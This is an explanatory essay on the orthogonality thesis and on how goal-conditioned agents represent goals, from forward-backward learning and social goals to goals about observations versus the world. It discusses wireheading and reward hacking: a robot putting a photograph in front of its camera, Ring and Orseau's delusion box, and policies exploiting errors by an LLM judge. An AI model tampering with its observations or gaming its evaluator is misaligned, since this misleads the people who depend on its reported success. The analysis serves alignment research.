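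Longer lists do not always help. In one of Tu and colleagues' mazes, the success rate with the standard calculation of z fell from 74% to 9% when the list grew from 50 numbers to 500. That calculation picks the z whose implied rewards are closest to the user's rewards on average over all states. If only a few states are valuable, it can fit the many worthless states well and still get the valuable ones wrong. The new method adds a term that pushes the implied rewards of good states above those of bad ones, and its success rate was between 79% and 88% at every length they tried.

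The designer's choices also affect which goals the agent can accept. *Regularized Latent Dynamics Prediction* notes that learning these representations from one step to the next requires choosing a class of policies or reward functions in advance. In Ms. Pacman, Touati and Ollivier gave the backward network only the player's position, so their agent could accept any reward function that depends only on that position, but none that depends on how many dots are left.

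### Goals that no reward function can state

Even a perfect forward-backward agent accepts only ordinary reward functions, which cannot express some simple tasks, such as pressing different buttons in the left and right rooms. Bagatella and colleagues extended the method to objectives that are smooth functions of the whole pattern of visits, such as exploring as evenly as possible. An ordinary forward-backward agent may fail at such objectives because it learns only policies that always take the same action in a given state. With one state and two buttons, it might never learn to press each button half the time.

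Their version, Soft FB, rewards the agent for some randomness during training, so it learns policies that range from completely random to almost fixed. They proved that, if training is perfect, these policies include a nearly optimal one for every objective of the new kind.

The button task is one of these objectives. Let *p* be the chance of pressing red in the left room and *q* the chance of pressing red in the right room. The score

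*p*(1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*)*q*

is 1 for both acceptable policies and 0 for always red or always blue. One can calculate *p* and *q* from how often the robot makes each press, since it spends half its time in each room. Soft FB's family includes a policy that comes as close as the user likes to a score of 1. The theorem doesn't say how to find the right z, so the program has to search for it once it has the objective.

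### Design-time and runtime orthogonality

In *Orthogonality is expensive*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge distinguished orthogonality in design, which means that engineers can build a system to pursue any goal, from orthogonality at runtime, which means that a finished system can switch between arbitrary goals while it operates. Millidge argued that runtime orthogonality requires a lot of resources and that engineers should not expect it by default.

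The clearest case of runtime orthogonality is a planner whose scoring formula is a separate part, like the designs for which Armstrong thought the thesis trivially true. Such a system can switch goals freely, but it has to plan again at every step. Most learning agents avoid this repeated planning by storing its results in a policy, which may be useless for another goal. An agent trained on a single reward can reduce computation further by ignoring facts that don't affect that reward, though those facts might matter for other goals.

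Tirinzoni and colleagues' experiments give a rough idea of the tradeoffs. A planner that did not need to learn its own model of the body earned about 18% more reward than Meta Motivo, but it took at least 30 minutes for a 300-step attempt. Meta Motivo took 12 seconds, including the time to calculate z. Agents retrained for each reward earned more than either, but they can't change goals.

Training an agent across several environments can also reduce its performance. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) found that behavioural foundation models could adapt to new reward functions on one grid, but their performance collapsed when training covered several grids with the cells rearranged. In a test with a simulated humanoid, training under varied wind and gravity increased the error in copying movements by 13%. Adding a network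 that infers the current physics from recent experience reduced the increase to 4%. Under conditions outside the training range, the agents trained with variation did better than the one trained without it. The agents that switch goals most freely have thus mostly done so in one familiar environment, which limits what we can infer from them about intelligence in general.

Readers objected that Bostrom's thesis concerns only which designs are possible, and Millidge conceded that "orthogonality" might be the wrong word for the ability to switch goals at runtime. The thesis doesn't require that ability, so the difficulty of switching is no objection to it, and an agent that switches badly is weak evidence against it. The difficulty does matter to the argument from goal-conditioned agents, because that argument's evidence comes from switching at runtime.

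### The exchange on efficiency

The strong form of the thesis says that wanting something for its own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of achieving it, so any loss of efficiency from generality matters here. Yudkowsky discussed this with Paul Christiano, another AI alignment researcher, in the comments on Arbital's entry. He proposed that the thesis would be true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources and about equally advanced technology.

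Christiano had assumed a stricter standard, on which the paperclip maximiser's efficiency approaches that of the best agent as both become more sophisticated. He thought 99% confidence in the thesis was far too high even if the maximiser only had to be 50% as efficient as the best agent, though he would still call that version "very likely". He also thought the thesis was more likely to fail for human values than for paperclips.

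He gave several ways in which goals might affect efficiency. A large mind may contain processes that tend to spread even when this harms its overall goal, and suppressing them may take constant effort. A system whose only goal was to expand its influence might need less of this effort. Some useful algorithms might naturally optimise sensory data, so that using them for anything else would take up a fixed share of the agent's resources. A goal also takes up storage. If it fills only a ten-millionth of a percent of a system's storage, small parts of the system cannot each hold a copy, so they have to work without it. A more complex goal would then take at least slightly more resources to pursue. A short pointer such as "whatever is written in the envelope" would reduce this difference, but even a pointer might be longer than the simplest goals.

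Christiano did not think a small loss would be disastrous. In a simple model of two competing projects whose productivity varies randomly, typically by a factor of two, a project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of being the more productive.

Yudkowsky's entry, by contrast, argues for the orthogonality thesis. Theorists can already specify agents with unlimited computing power that would pursue any goal they are given. Someone who denies the thesis must therefore hold that such agents can be made efficient for only some goals.

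Forward-backward representations are a small example of how making an agent efficient can make some goals harder for it to pursue than others. With lists long enough for every combination of state and action, exact representations exist and cover all reward functions. Shortening the lists makes learning practical but has this uneven effect on goals. In the corridor, being in cell 4 is in no relevant way harder than being in the right half, yet the agent can reliably pursue only the second goal. It therefore lacks the property that the strong form describes. This does not refute the thesis, because the loss comes from a particular choice of B. If B marked cell 4 separately, an agent with a list of the same length could pursue that goal but would no longer be able to pursue some others.

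### Harder goals or a less flexible agent

Meta Motivo's recordings made some goals easier for it than others. It reached its poses 48% of the time, while agents trained for one pose at a time succeeded 98% of the time, so the poses were achievable. Tirinzoni and colleagues also report that Meta Motivo struggles with movements on the ground and others that are far from its recordings. The strong form allows some goals to be harder than others, but that doesn't explain why other agents did so much better on the same poses.

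Meta Motivo's score of 61% also partly reflects a second goal that the user cannot remove. Its training added an incentive to move like the people in the recordings, so it never pursues the user's reward alone. When 50 people compared its behaviour on the reward tasks with that of the retrained agents, they judged that both did what was intended about equally often, but found Meta Motivo more human-like in 83% of cases.

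Other results also suggest that the differences come partly from the agent, not just the goal. Tu and colleagues changed only how they calculated z, without retraining the networks, and one agent's success rate at moving a single cube rose from 20% to 56%. The policy already had the skill, but the old calculation had failed to give it the right goal. Different agents also struggle with different goals, which the difficulty of the goals alone can't explain. In Zheng and colleagues' tests, their simplified version of forward-backward learning earned 645 points controlling a four-legged body, while a method called HILP earned 352. On tasks of moving a cube, HILP succeeded 30% of the time and the simplified method 3%.

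These agents are therefore not fully orthogonal at runtime, and differences in difficulty only partly explain why they do better on some goals than others. But their weaknesses come from their recordings, their lists of numbers and the way they receive goals, and one design often does well on goals that another handles badly. None of the goals in these experiments is a counterexample to the thesis, because none was both easy to achieve and out of reach for every agent.

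The percentages also don't answer Christiano's question. Meta Motivo's 61% compares an agent that can take many goals with agents built for one, while Yudkowsky's 95% compares agents with different goals, each of which could be built for its own. The closest evidence on how the performance lost to generality changes with ability comes from a larger version of Meta Motivo, with 288 million adjustable weights instead of 25 million. It earned 72% as much reward as the same retrained agents and reached 66% of its poses. But the retrained agents did not get larger networks, so the improvement may come from size alone, and it is weak evidence about whether a much more intelligent agent would still lose performance by being general.

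## Goals that depend on other people

Meta Motivo and similar agents accept many goals about their own bodies and surroundings, but people also want to be trusted, to help their friends and to win elections. A *socially defined goal* is one whose achievement depends on other people's minds, choices or institutions. Researchers have seldom studied such goals in learning agents. Colas and colleagues noted in their survey that deep reinforcement learning rarely considers social interactions, and that when it does, it treats them as direct teaching.

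A state that describes only the positions of bodies and objects leaves out most of what these goals are about. The table shows what a fuller description would have to include for four kinds of goal.

| Kind of goal | Example | What the state must include |
|---|---|---|
| Changing what others do | Ann is holding the box | Ann's body and the box |
| Helping or hindering | Ann gets what she wants | what Ann wants |
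| Being believed or trusted | Ann believes that the lamp is on | what Ann believes, and how she would act |
| Holding a status | being the elected mayor | votes, records and what people accept |

With these additions, one can try to list the states that count as success and use them as a goal set. This is easy for goals about what others do, but the other kinds raise further problems.

### Goals about what others do

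*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that the AI company DeepMind trained in XLand, a collection of simulated 3D worlds for up to three players. Each goal was a formula that combined physical relations (being near something, being on it, seeing it or holding it) with "and", "or" and "not". In hide and seek, for example, the seeker's goal is "I see the opponent" and the hider's is "the opponent does not see me". There were about 200 relations to choose from, and a goal could contain up to three alternatives of three relations each, which allows more than 10¹⁸ goals.

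Each player received its own goal as an input but could not see the other players' goals. Games lasted 900 steps, and a player earned a reward of 1 for every step on which its goal was true. After training on 700,000 games, one agent could play capture the flag, which was not one of the training games.

Other players made these goals harder to achieve, but whether a goal was met still depended only on a single physical state. The agent also did not need to know what the other players wanted. If one of them held an object that mattered to the agent's goal, the agent would tag that player, which sent the player back to its starting point whatever it had intended to do with the object.

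The agents never scored on tasks that required the other player to hold a particular object. "The opponent holds the yellow sphere" is as easy to write as "I hold the yellow sphere", but achieving it requires the opponent to cooperate. Stooke and colleagues noted that a human could not solve these tasks either, so the failures are not counterexamples to the orthogonality thesis. They also don't show that target states are too narrow, because the agents could represent the goal but had no way to influence the opponent.

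### A reward for someone else's reward

Helping is different because the same action can help one person and hinder another. Ullman, Baker and colleagues, in *Help or Hinder* (2009), gave it a simple definition. If a robot's goal is to help or hinder Ann, its reward is

ρ × (Ann's expected reward) − (the cost of the robot's action).

The number ρ is positive if the robot's goal is to help Ann and negative if its goal is to hinder her. The size of ρ measures how much weight the robot gives Ann compared with its own effort.

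Suppose a boulder blocks Ann's path. The robot can clear it in three moves, which would raise Ann's expected reward by 2. As in the paper, each move lowers the robot's reward by 1, and each step spent standing still lowers it by 0.1. Clearing the path is worth 2ρ − 3 to the robot, and standing still for three steps is worth −0.3, so the robot helps if ρ is above 1.35. A robot with ρ = −2 would spend three moves putting a boulder in Ann's way if this lowered her expected reward by 2, because doing so is worth (−2) × (−2) − 3 = 1 to the robot.

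Ullman and colleagues used this definition to study how people recognise helping. They made 24 short animations of a large and a small figure in a maze with a flower and a tree. The small figure always wanted to reach one of the two plants. The large one either wanted to reach a plant too or wanted to help or hinder the small one. Twenty adults watched 96 clips, made by stopping each animation at four different points, and chose the goal they thought each figure had.

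The researchers compared these judgements with two models. The planning model worked backwards from the figures' movements to the goals that would best explain them. The other model used ten visual cues, such as the distance from each figure to the flower. The table shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's judgements about the large figure, where 1 is a perfect match.

| Goal | Planning model | Visual cues |
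|---|---|---|
| Reach the flower | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Reach the tree | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Help | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Hinder | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Visual cues were enough to recognise that a figure was heading for a plant, which is an ordinary target state, but they often failed to distinguish helping from hindering. The large figure could help by pushing the small one, moving a boulder or stepping aside, so no fixed arrangement of the figures corresponds to helping. This is good evidence that people's idea of helping depends on what the other person wants, but the researchers designed the figures' movements themselves, so it doesn't show what a trained agent can pursue.

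### Agents that reason about each other's goals

Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues (2022), in *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, built agents that act on a similar reward. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard mathematical model of states, actions and rewards.) Each agent's total reward is its reward for a physical goal, such as watering a tree, plus a positive or negative multiple of its estimate of the other agent's reward, minus a penalty for acting. It can't observe the other agent's goals, so it infers them from the other's movements.

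The other agent may be doing the same, so the method limits how far the reasoning goes. At level 0, an agent has only physical goals. At level 1, it can help or hinder, but it assumes that others have only physical goals. At level 2, it allows that others may also be trying to help or hinder. In one scenario from *Social Interactions as Recursive MDPs*, a red robot tries to help a yellow one by moving its watering can towards a tree. At level 1, the yellow robot follows the red one around without understanding that the red one is helping. At level 2, it works out where the red robot is going and meets it there.

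A follow-up, *Incorporating Rich Social Interactions Into MDPs* (Tejwani, Kuo and colleagues, 2021), added competition, coercion and exchange, in which the reward also depends on the other agent's intentions. An exchange, for example, requires both agents to be willing. The agents needed no training examples of these interactions.

Changing ρ from positive to negative turns a helper into a hinderer without affecting its ability to predict what others will do. This is close to what the orthogonality thesis claims. But these agents plan from a separate reward formula, and Armstrong thought the thesis was trivially true for this kind of design. They are therefore weaker evidence about trained networks, whose skills may depend on the goals they were trained to pursue.

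### Putting people's wants into the state

Suppose Ann is on the 25-cell floor and wants to be in a particular cell. If the state includes both her position and the cell she wants, there are 25 × 25 = 625 possible states, and she is where she wants to be in 25 of them. Those 25 states form a goal set, so "Ann gets what she wants" looks like an ordinary target state.

A capable agent could reach this target without helping Ann, by persuading her to want the cell she is already in. The state can rule this out only if it records what she wanted at the start, which makes helping a temporally extended goal. The problem does not come up in the experiments with figures and robots, because no agent there can change another's physical goal. A number such as ρ also makes the goal graded, since the robot has to weigh Ann's success against its own effort.

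Another difficulty arises when two agents' goals refer to each other. Suppose robot A wants only that robot B achieves its goal, and robot B wants only that A fails. If A succeeds, then B has succeeded, so A has failed. If A fails, then B has succeeded, so A has succeeded. No description of the world, however detailed, can consistently count either robot as having succeeded or failed. Levels of reasoning avoid the contradiction by starting from physical goals, but these two robots have none. Every outcome would therefore give them the same reward, apart from the penalty for moving.

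This limits target states but does not threaten the thesis. Either robot could pursue its goal if the other wanted something ordinary, such as being in (3,4). The goals are incoherent only in combination, much like Yudkowsky's example of a number of apples that is both even and odd.

#### The anti-agent

Armstrong used the goal of hindering someone to argue that engineers who could build a human-level AI could give it a very wide range of goals. He imagined an *anti-agent*, whose only goal is to frustrate the plans of one particular agent. He noted that vengeful people already behave a little like this, and that an engineer would only have to make the tendency more extreme. There could then be an anti-agent for every agent with a goal.

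Armstrong's anti-agent might ruin its enemy's country even after the enemy has died, because the enemy would have hated that. A state description that covers only living people's minds would not be enough for this goal. The anti-agent also needs a record of what its enemy wanted, and perhaps a way to work out what the enemy would have wanted in situations that never came up. The goal is still easy to describe, and a capable agent could clearly pursue it.

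### Beliefs, trust and status

Goals about beliefs fit into goal sets more easily. If a lamp is either on or off, and Ann believes it is one or the other, there are four possible states. "Ann believes the lamp is on" is true in two of them, and "Ann is right about the lamp" is true in a different pair. Tejwani and colleagues suggested that extending their method so that agents also reason about each other's beliefs would cover goals such as convincing someone that something is true.

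Trust is partly a matter of what someone would do. If Ann trusts a robot, she would lend it her keys on request, even if it never asks. A complete description of her mind would include this disposition, so "Ann trusts the robot" could also be a target state. But nobody has such a description, so the robot has to rely on signs of trust.

Some statuses exist only because people accept them. If everyone in a group of friends treats Ann as its leader, she is its leader, so a description of what they all accept is enough to determine whether she leads. An elected office also has rules about how someone comes to hold it. If someone forges the count and burns the ballots, the town could end up with the same records and beliefs as after an honest win. The goal "be accepted as mayor" can therefore be defined by the present state of people's minds, but "be fairly elected mayor" also depends on the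 past.

### Who decides whether the agent succeeded

In XLand, code checked the positions of players and objects, so the test was exact but limited to physical relations. More recent agents take social goals written in ordinary language, which simple code cannot check.

In *Sotopia-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to pursue goals that depend on other people in conversation. Two models play characters in a scenario, such as a negotiation, and each has a goal that the other cannot see. The trained model takes its goal and the conversation so far as input, so a user can give it a new goal without retraining it.

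1. After each training conversation, another language model reads it, along with the character's goal, and scores how well the character achieved that goal.
2. The judge also estimates how much each remark contributed, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the conversation scored 9 and a remark's contribution was 0.5, the remark gets 4.5.
3. The judge scores the remarks in the same way for other qualities, such as maintaining the relationship and learning new information, and the program combines the scores.
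4. A separate model learns to predict these combined scores from the conversation up to that point, and its predictions serve as rewards for training the policy.

The trained policy averaged 8.31 out of 10 for achieving its goals across all scenarios and 7.17 on a harder set, better than earlier methods. The goals are far more varied than those in XLand, and the scores are graded and cover a whole conversation. *Adaptive Social Learning via Mode Policy Optimization for Language Agents* (2025) lists some of the test's separate scales, including −5 to 5 for the relationship and −10 to 0 for following social rules and the law.

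A high score may not mean that the other character's mind has changed, because the judge sees only the conversation and must infer from the character's words whether persuasion worked. *SDPO* (2025) reports that ratings by the language model GPT-4o for goals and relationships closely match human ratings. This agreement is reassuring for typical conversations, but less so for an agent trained on the judge's scores. Suppose a judge wrongly passes 5% of failed attempts, and an agent tries 100 approaches that all fail. If the judge's errors are independent, the chance of it passing at least one is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%, and training will then favour that approach. Yu and colleagues report that scoring several qualities reduces this problem.

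One conversation is also too short to show lasting trust. *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) tested language models over a series of interactions. Models with a simple memory got worse at achieving their goals as the series went on, while people continued to do well. Language models have improved a lot since then, so current ones may not decline this way, but the test shows why a score from a single conversation can be misleading.

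Human judges do not always settle the question either. In the follow-up by Tejwani and colleagues, 12 people watched videos of 72 scenarios and chose the interaction they thought one robot intended. They were right 82% of the time overall and 95% of the time for conflict, but only 62% of the time for competition. If onlookers decided whether a robot had competed, they would reject more than a third of the attempts by robots that followed the researchers' definition.

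The people concerned have more authority than onlookers on some of these questions. Ann knows better than a stranger whether she trusts the robot, though she may say she does out of politeness. A group that accepts someone as its leader cannot be mistaken about who its leader is, because its acceptance makes that person the leader. Convincing the judges is therefore enough to achieve a goal like becoming leader, but if the goal is to help Ann, convincing them without helping her is cheating, as deceiving one's own sensors would be.

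### Goals that specify motives

Suppose Ben wants Ann to trust him for being trustworthy. This goal depends on a fact about Ann, that she trusts Ben, and a fact about Ben, that he would keep a promise even if breaking it would benefit him more and nobody could find out. Ann's trust must also result from Ben's trustworthiness and not from, say, clever advertising.

An agent that wants only to be trusted has a reason to keep its promises while people are watching. A test in XLand shows how little outward behaviour can reveal about motives. A player could move either of two equally convenient spheres, one of which the other player wanted. As training went on, the agents increasingly left that sphere alone, even though this did not generally raise their own test scores. An onlooker might call this considerate, although none of the agents had that as a goal.

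Yudkowsky's version of the orthogonality thesis covers goals about results, not ways of thinking. His Arbital entry adds that nice AIs are among the possible designs, to the extent that a person offered a billion dollars to be nice to someone could say how to do it. By this test, the thesis covers being kind to Ann, since a well-paid person could find out what she needs and provide it.

The test does not work for a goal such as being kind to Ann for no reward, because a person who accepts the billion dollars has already failed, however well they treat her. This is a principled reason to leave such goals out. The thesis compares wanting a result with being paid to produce it, and here the payment makes the result impossible.

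Trustworthiness is a less clear case. A trustworthy agent keeps its promises even when nobody could find out. This is a pattern of behaviour across many situations, and agents that think in very different ways could all have it, so the goal of being trustworthy seems to fall within the thesis as long as it does not also specify why the agent keeps its promises. A target state could represent this goal only if the state included the agent's own program, or at least a reliable summary of what the program would do.

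### Richness and measurement

Making Ann believe that the lamp is on is a goal with a simple set of target states, but nobody can observe all of them. If an agent failed at this goal because its designers could not check her beliefs, the failure would not show that target states are too narrow. The same is true of gaining her trust or being accepted as a leader. Success with these goals would mainly test measurement and the agent's skill with people.

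Helping Ann is a better test of richness, because it would be difficult even if the agent could read her mind. The agent would still need to know what she originally wanted and how much effort her success was worth, and would need a way to handle goals that refer to each other. Being fairly elected also tests richness, because it depends on how the votes were cast and counted. Other agents have learned to pursue graded goals or goals about the past, but they did not have to work out what another person wanted.

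One of Armstrong's arguments also depends on measurement. His combined system, in which a simple part punishes an intelligent part for making too little progress, works only if the simple part can measure progress, and he explicitly set aside the difficulties of measuring goals. Another of his arguments avoids this problem. He pointed out that human goals are extremely varied, and he thought that if people could build a human-level AI at all, they could probably give it any goal that some person has had, for instance by copying a brain in software. Some people want to be trusted or elected for its own sake, so this argument supports the thesis for social goals at roughly human intelligence, whether or not anyone can write those goals as target states.

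The *Sotopia-RL* policy is the closest of these systems to a goal-conditioned agent with a broad range of social goals. It strengthens the premise that such agents' goals are varied enough to represent final goals in general, but only as far as the judge's scores can be trusted. The experiments are good evidence that a single policy can score well on many social goals, but weaker evidence that it can change what people believe or give them what they want.

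## Goals about the world and goals about the agent's own observations

A judge who reads only a transcript can be wrong about whether someone was persuaded, and a robot that relies on a camera can be wrong about where an object is. As Park and colleagues note, many goal-conditioned agents receive their goal as a raw observation, such as an image. Different states can produce the same image, so an agent may match it without bringing about what the user wanted. Most goals in the debate about orthogonality, including making paperclips, are about the world, so an agent that only pursues images of paperclips would be weak evidence that agents can pursue paperclips themselves.

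### A diamond and a photograph of it

Suppose a user gives a robot a picture of a diamond in a display case, and the robot has time for one of two plans. It can fetch the diamond and lock it in the case, which succeeds with probability 0.7. Or it can place a photograph of the full case in front of its camera, which succeeds with probability 0.95. If either plan fails, the camera shows an empty case.

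| Plan | Chance that the camera shows the diamond | Chance that the diamond is in the case |
|---|---|---|
| Secure the diamond | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Place the photograph | 0.95 | 0 |

A robot whose goal is the image will place the photograph, and a robot whose goal is the diamond will fetch the diamond. Both use the same four probabilities, so they can be equally good at predicting and planning. If the first robot had time to try both plans, it could match the image with probability 1 − 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.985. If placing the photograph is quicker, discounting gives this robot a reason to try that first and fetch the diamond only if the photograph fails.

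"The diamond is in the case" and "the camera shows a diamond" are both goal sets if the state includes the photograph. Whether the diamond is in the case and whether the photograph is in front of the camera give four possible states, and therefore 15 non-empty goal sets. The camera shows a diamond in three of the states and an empty case in the fourth. A test on a single picture can therefore express only three goal sets: the three states that show a diamond, the one that shows an empty case, and all four. It cannot express "the diamond is in the case", although that is an ordinary target-state goal.

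Hindsight relabeling can teach the robot to use the photograph. If the program stores the final image of each attempt as its goal, an attempt that ended with the photograph in place counts as a success at reaching the diamond picture. The designer can relabel with the true state instead in a simulation, but often has only the recordings from a physical robot.

### AIXI and its inputs

AIXI is Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal agent with unlimited computing power. It considers every program that could be producing its observations, gives shorter programs more weight, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. It receives the reward as one of its inputs. AIXI-tl is a version with limits on computing time and program length.

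In the Arbital entry, Yudkowsky wrote that it would be hard to adapt this design, whose goals can only be functions of its sensory data, to the goal of creating massive diamonds. One difficulty is that the programs AIXI considers may describe the world in different terms. One might represent atoms and another only pixels, so a designer cannot point to a variable in each that means "diamond". *Universal agents and utility functions* compares the reward to bars on a screen. AIXI tries to make the bars as high as possible but cannot connect them to any pattern in the environment.

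Armstrong relied on AIXI when he argued that the orthogonality thesis holds for theoretical agents. He wrote that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, and that AIXI will then pursue it better than any other agent. In a footnote, he acknowledged that measuring a goal raises subtle problems, including how symbols get their meaning, but he set them aside. These problems matter in the diamond example, where AIXI gets its reward for the photograph if the camera does the measuring. Armstrong's argument therefore covers only goals that someone can measure reliably even when the agent would gain from a false measurement.

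### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, Ring and Orseau studied this problem with an imaginary device called a delusion box. It sits between the environment and the agent, and the agent can program it to change any observation before it arrives. Ring and Orseau compared four kinds of ideal agent. One of them seeks a goal defined only by its observations, and each step of delay halves the value of achieving that goal.

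Suppose the agent needs ten steps to achieve the goal honestly and three to produce the right observations with the box. If it thinks the box exists with probability P, cheating is worth at least P/8 and honest work at most 1/1,024. The agent will therefore cheat once P is above 1/128, which is less than 1%. An agent that maximises reward needs to be more confident that the box exists, because using it means giving up the reward it could have earned honestly. If it expects to average half the maximum reward without the box, it will use the box once P is above two thirds.

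An agent that tries to predict its next observation also uses the box to make its observations predictable. Only an agent that seeks knowledge has a reason to avoid constant use, since it learns nothing about the rest of the world from observations it has written itself. Ring and Orseau gave arguments rather than full proofs for most of these results, but the argument about goals is simple. If a goal refers only to observations, and the agent can produce them more easily than the events that would normally cause them, a capable agent will produce the observations directly.

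### Christiano's worry about training

AIXI-tl's limits do not count against the orthogonality thesis if another design can have goals about the world. For example, a planner that knows the two probabilities in the last column of the diamond table and picks the larger one has a goal about the diamond.

Paul Christiano's worry is harder to answer because it concerns powerful systems in general. The Arbital entry, which includes a caveat that it may misquote him, reports that he sees a significant probability that only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems with limited computing resources. One possible reason is that only direct functions of sense data can be supervised well enough when such a system retrains itself. Suppose a robot keeps improving its own planning software. It can easily check whether a change produces better camera images, but it may have no comparable check for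 diamonds out of view. The changes could then gradually make it care about images instead of diamonds.

Christiano did not think this outcome was the most likely, but if it turned out to be right, it would count against the strong form of the thesis. Arbital's entry says that special difficulties in continuing to pursue a goal would contradict the thesis, even if working out how to achieve the goal is easy. A simple diamond planner does not settle this question, because it does not retrain itself.

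### Goals about a learned model

A designer can also define the goal in terms of the agent's model of the world. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, started from his concern for his dogs. They were out of sight, but he was confident that they were resting in the kitchen and judged them reasonably happy. He was evaluating his mental model of the dogs, which he had inferred from what he had seen and heard. He would therefore want to avoid any delusion that made the model less accurate.

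His proposal has two steps. The agent first infers a model of the environment from its actions and observations, and then calculates utility from the states in that model. If it is unsure which state is the true one, it averages over the possibilities:

utility of a history = Σ (probability of a hidden state, given the history) × (utility of that state).

Hibbard tested this on a small world with three hidden yes-or-no variables. The agent can observe two of them, and its goal is to choose an action that matches the third. It can also overwrite its observations, using a simple delusion box. The third variable always equals the value that one of the observed variables had a step earlier, so an agent that keeps observing is always right. The variables follow a fixed pattern, except that at each step one of them has a 1% chance of taking the opposite value.

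An agent that overwrites its observations has to extrapolate from the last real ones. Its chance of matching the third variable falls, according to Hibbard's equations.

| Steps without real observations | Chance of being right |
|---|---|
| 0 | 100% |
| 7 | 96% |
| 70 | 72% |
| 700 | 50% |

The agent therefore has a reason not to use the box, even without being told that delusion is bad. Its goal is clearly about something it never observes directly. But the reason depends on the world being partly unpredictable. Hibbard noted that in a deterministic world, an agent with an accurate model no longer needs observations, so it would lose nothing by using the box.

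The approach also needs a description of the goal that matches something in the learned model. Hibbard's example is the goal that John Smith is healthy, which requires the agent to recognise both John Smith and health. If nothing in the model fits the description, the agent fails or has to keep looking. A commenter on the Arbital entry asked whether an agent could maximise phlogiston, a substance that early chemists wrongly thought burning things released. An accurate model would contain no phlogiston, so the agent would have nothing to maximise. Like other impossible goals, this one doesn't count against the orthogonality thesis.

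An inaccurate model causes failures of a more ordinary kind. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* gives the example of someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer and shoots himself while trying to dry his hair.

### When the agent's model changes

A goal defined in terms of an agent's first model of the world may not be well defined in a better one. De Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, imagined an agent that knows classical physics and whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts quantum physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so it has to work out what its goal now means. De Blanc called this an *ontological crisis*. Defining goals by observations would avoid the problem, because the possible observations stay the same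 when the model changes. De Blanc found this unsatisfactory because people who build agents care about the environment, and a reward signal is only a proxy for it.

De Blanc's own method translates each state of the new model into states of the old one. It searches for the translation that lets each model best reproduce the other's predictions. In his example, an agent thinks it is in a corridor with four cells and then discovers that there are five. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. The table shows the translation his program found. The last column applies that translation to a second goal, which he did not use.

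| Cell in the new model | Matching cell in the old model | Value if the goal is the right end | Value if the goal is the second cell from the left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | about 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end stays the same, and the agent can see when it is there. The second goal, which concerns a cell that looks the same to the agent as the next cell to its right, changes from a yes-or-no goal into a graded one. The graded goal may be reasonable, but someone has to decide whether it is what the user meant.

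De Blanc described his method as ad hoc and too slow for large models, but it shows, on a very small scale, that an agent can keep a goal about the world after learning that its model of the world was wrong. An agent whose goal is a fixed image does not have to adapt its goal when its model changes, which is one reason observation goals are easier to build.

### Goals about states the agent must infer

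Suppose the robot has tried to put the diamond in the case and its camera now shows a diamond. The attempt works 70% of the time, and when it fails, a prankster puts up the photograph 10% of the time. The probability that the diamond is really there is

0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.96.

A robot whose goal is the image has finished, but one whose goal is for the diamond to be in the case still assigns a 4% probability to the diamond not being there. It therefore has a reason to look at the case from the side, if that is easy and it has time to try again.

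The second robot also gains nothing from placing the photograph itself. Because it remembers doing so, the picture gives it no evidence about the case. More generally, if an agent reasons correctly, its current belief equals the average of the beliefs it expects to have after its next observation, so it cannot expect to make success more likely just by choosing what to see.

The goal still has to be about the diamond, not the robot's confidence. If the robot could place the photograph and then erase its memory of doing so, it would later be about 96% confident that the diamond was in the case. A robot that wanted to be confident would do this, but one that wants the diamond to be in the case, and judges plans by its present beliefs, would give the plan no chance of success.

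In *Why Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning Works*, Lawrence and Mesbah (2025) studied a goal of this kind. Their agent cannot observe the full state, so it keeps a probability distribution over the possible states and updates it after every measurement. Its reward at each step is the probability density of the next hidden state, evaluated at the goal and averaged over the states the agent might currently be in. The agent may therefore benefit from an action that mainly helps it learn about the hidden state.

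They tested this on a simulated chemical reactor with two concentrations and two temperatures. The agent controls the inflow and the cooling, and its goal is to bring one concentration to a chosen value. Two features of the reactions are uncertain, and the measurements are noisy. The agent represents its beliefs as a set of guesses about the state, and a program updates these guesses using a model of the reactor.

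Lawrence and Mesbah trained agents in three ways. In the first and simplest, the reactor was always the same and the agent saw its full state. In the second, the uncertain features varied during each attempt. In the third, each attempt had its own fixed but unknown features, as in the final tests. The researchers then ran each agent 1,000 times and measured how long the *true* concentration stayed near the goal. Agents with the probability-based reward did better when their training included the uncertainty. Agents with a standard penalty for squared distance from the goal did about equally well after all three kinds of training.

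This is good evidence that a learning agent can pursue a state it has to infer. But in one run with only ten guesses, the agent's estimate reached the goal before the true concentration did, so an estimate can be inaccurate for a while even when the agent hasn't tampered with it. The experiment also tested only one kind of goal, used a model that the researchers supplied, and gave the agent no way to tamper with its measurements. It therefore provides little evidence about whether one set of weights could switch between many goals about hidden states.

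### What a full history adds

A history of observations contains more than the last image. A video of the robot carrying a card to its camera differs from a video of it carrying a diamond to the case, even if both end with the same picture. But a delusion box that controls every input could also produce the second video. Adding the agent's actions to the history solves this problem, because the history then includes the decision to use the box.

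With actions included, a score for histories can reproduce a goal about the world. Let *h* be everything the agent has done and observed by the end of an attempt, and let its score be the probability that the diamond is in the case given *h*. The average score is

Σ P(*h*) × P(diamond | *h*) = P(diamond),

so an agent that maximises the average score chooses the plan with the best chance of securing the diamond. The history in which it places the photograph and sees a diamond gets 0. The one in which it locks up the diamond and sees it there gets 1.

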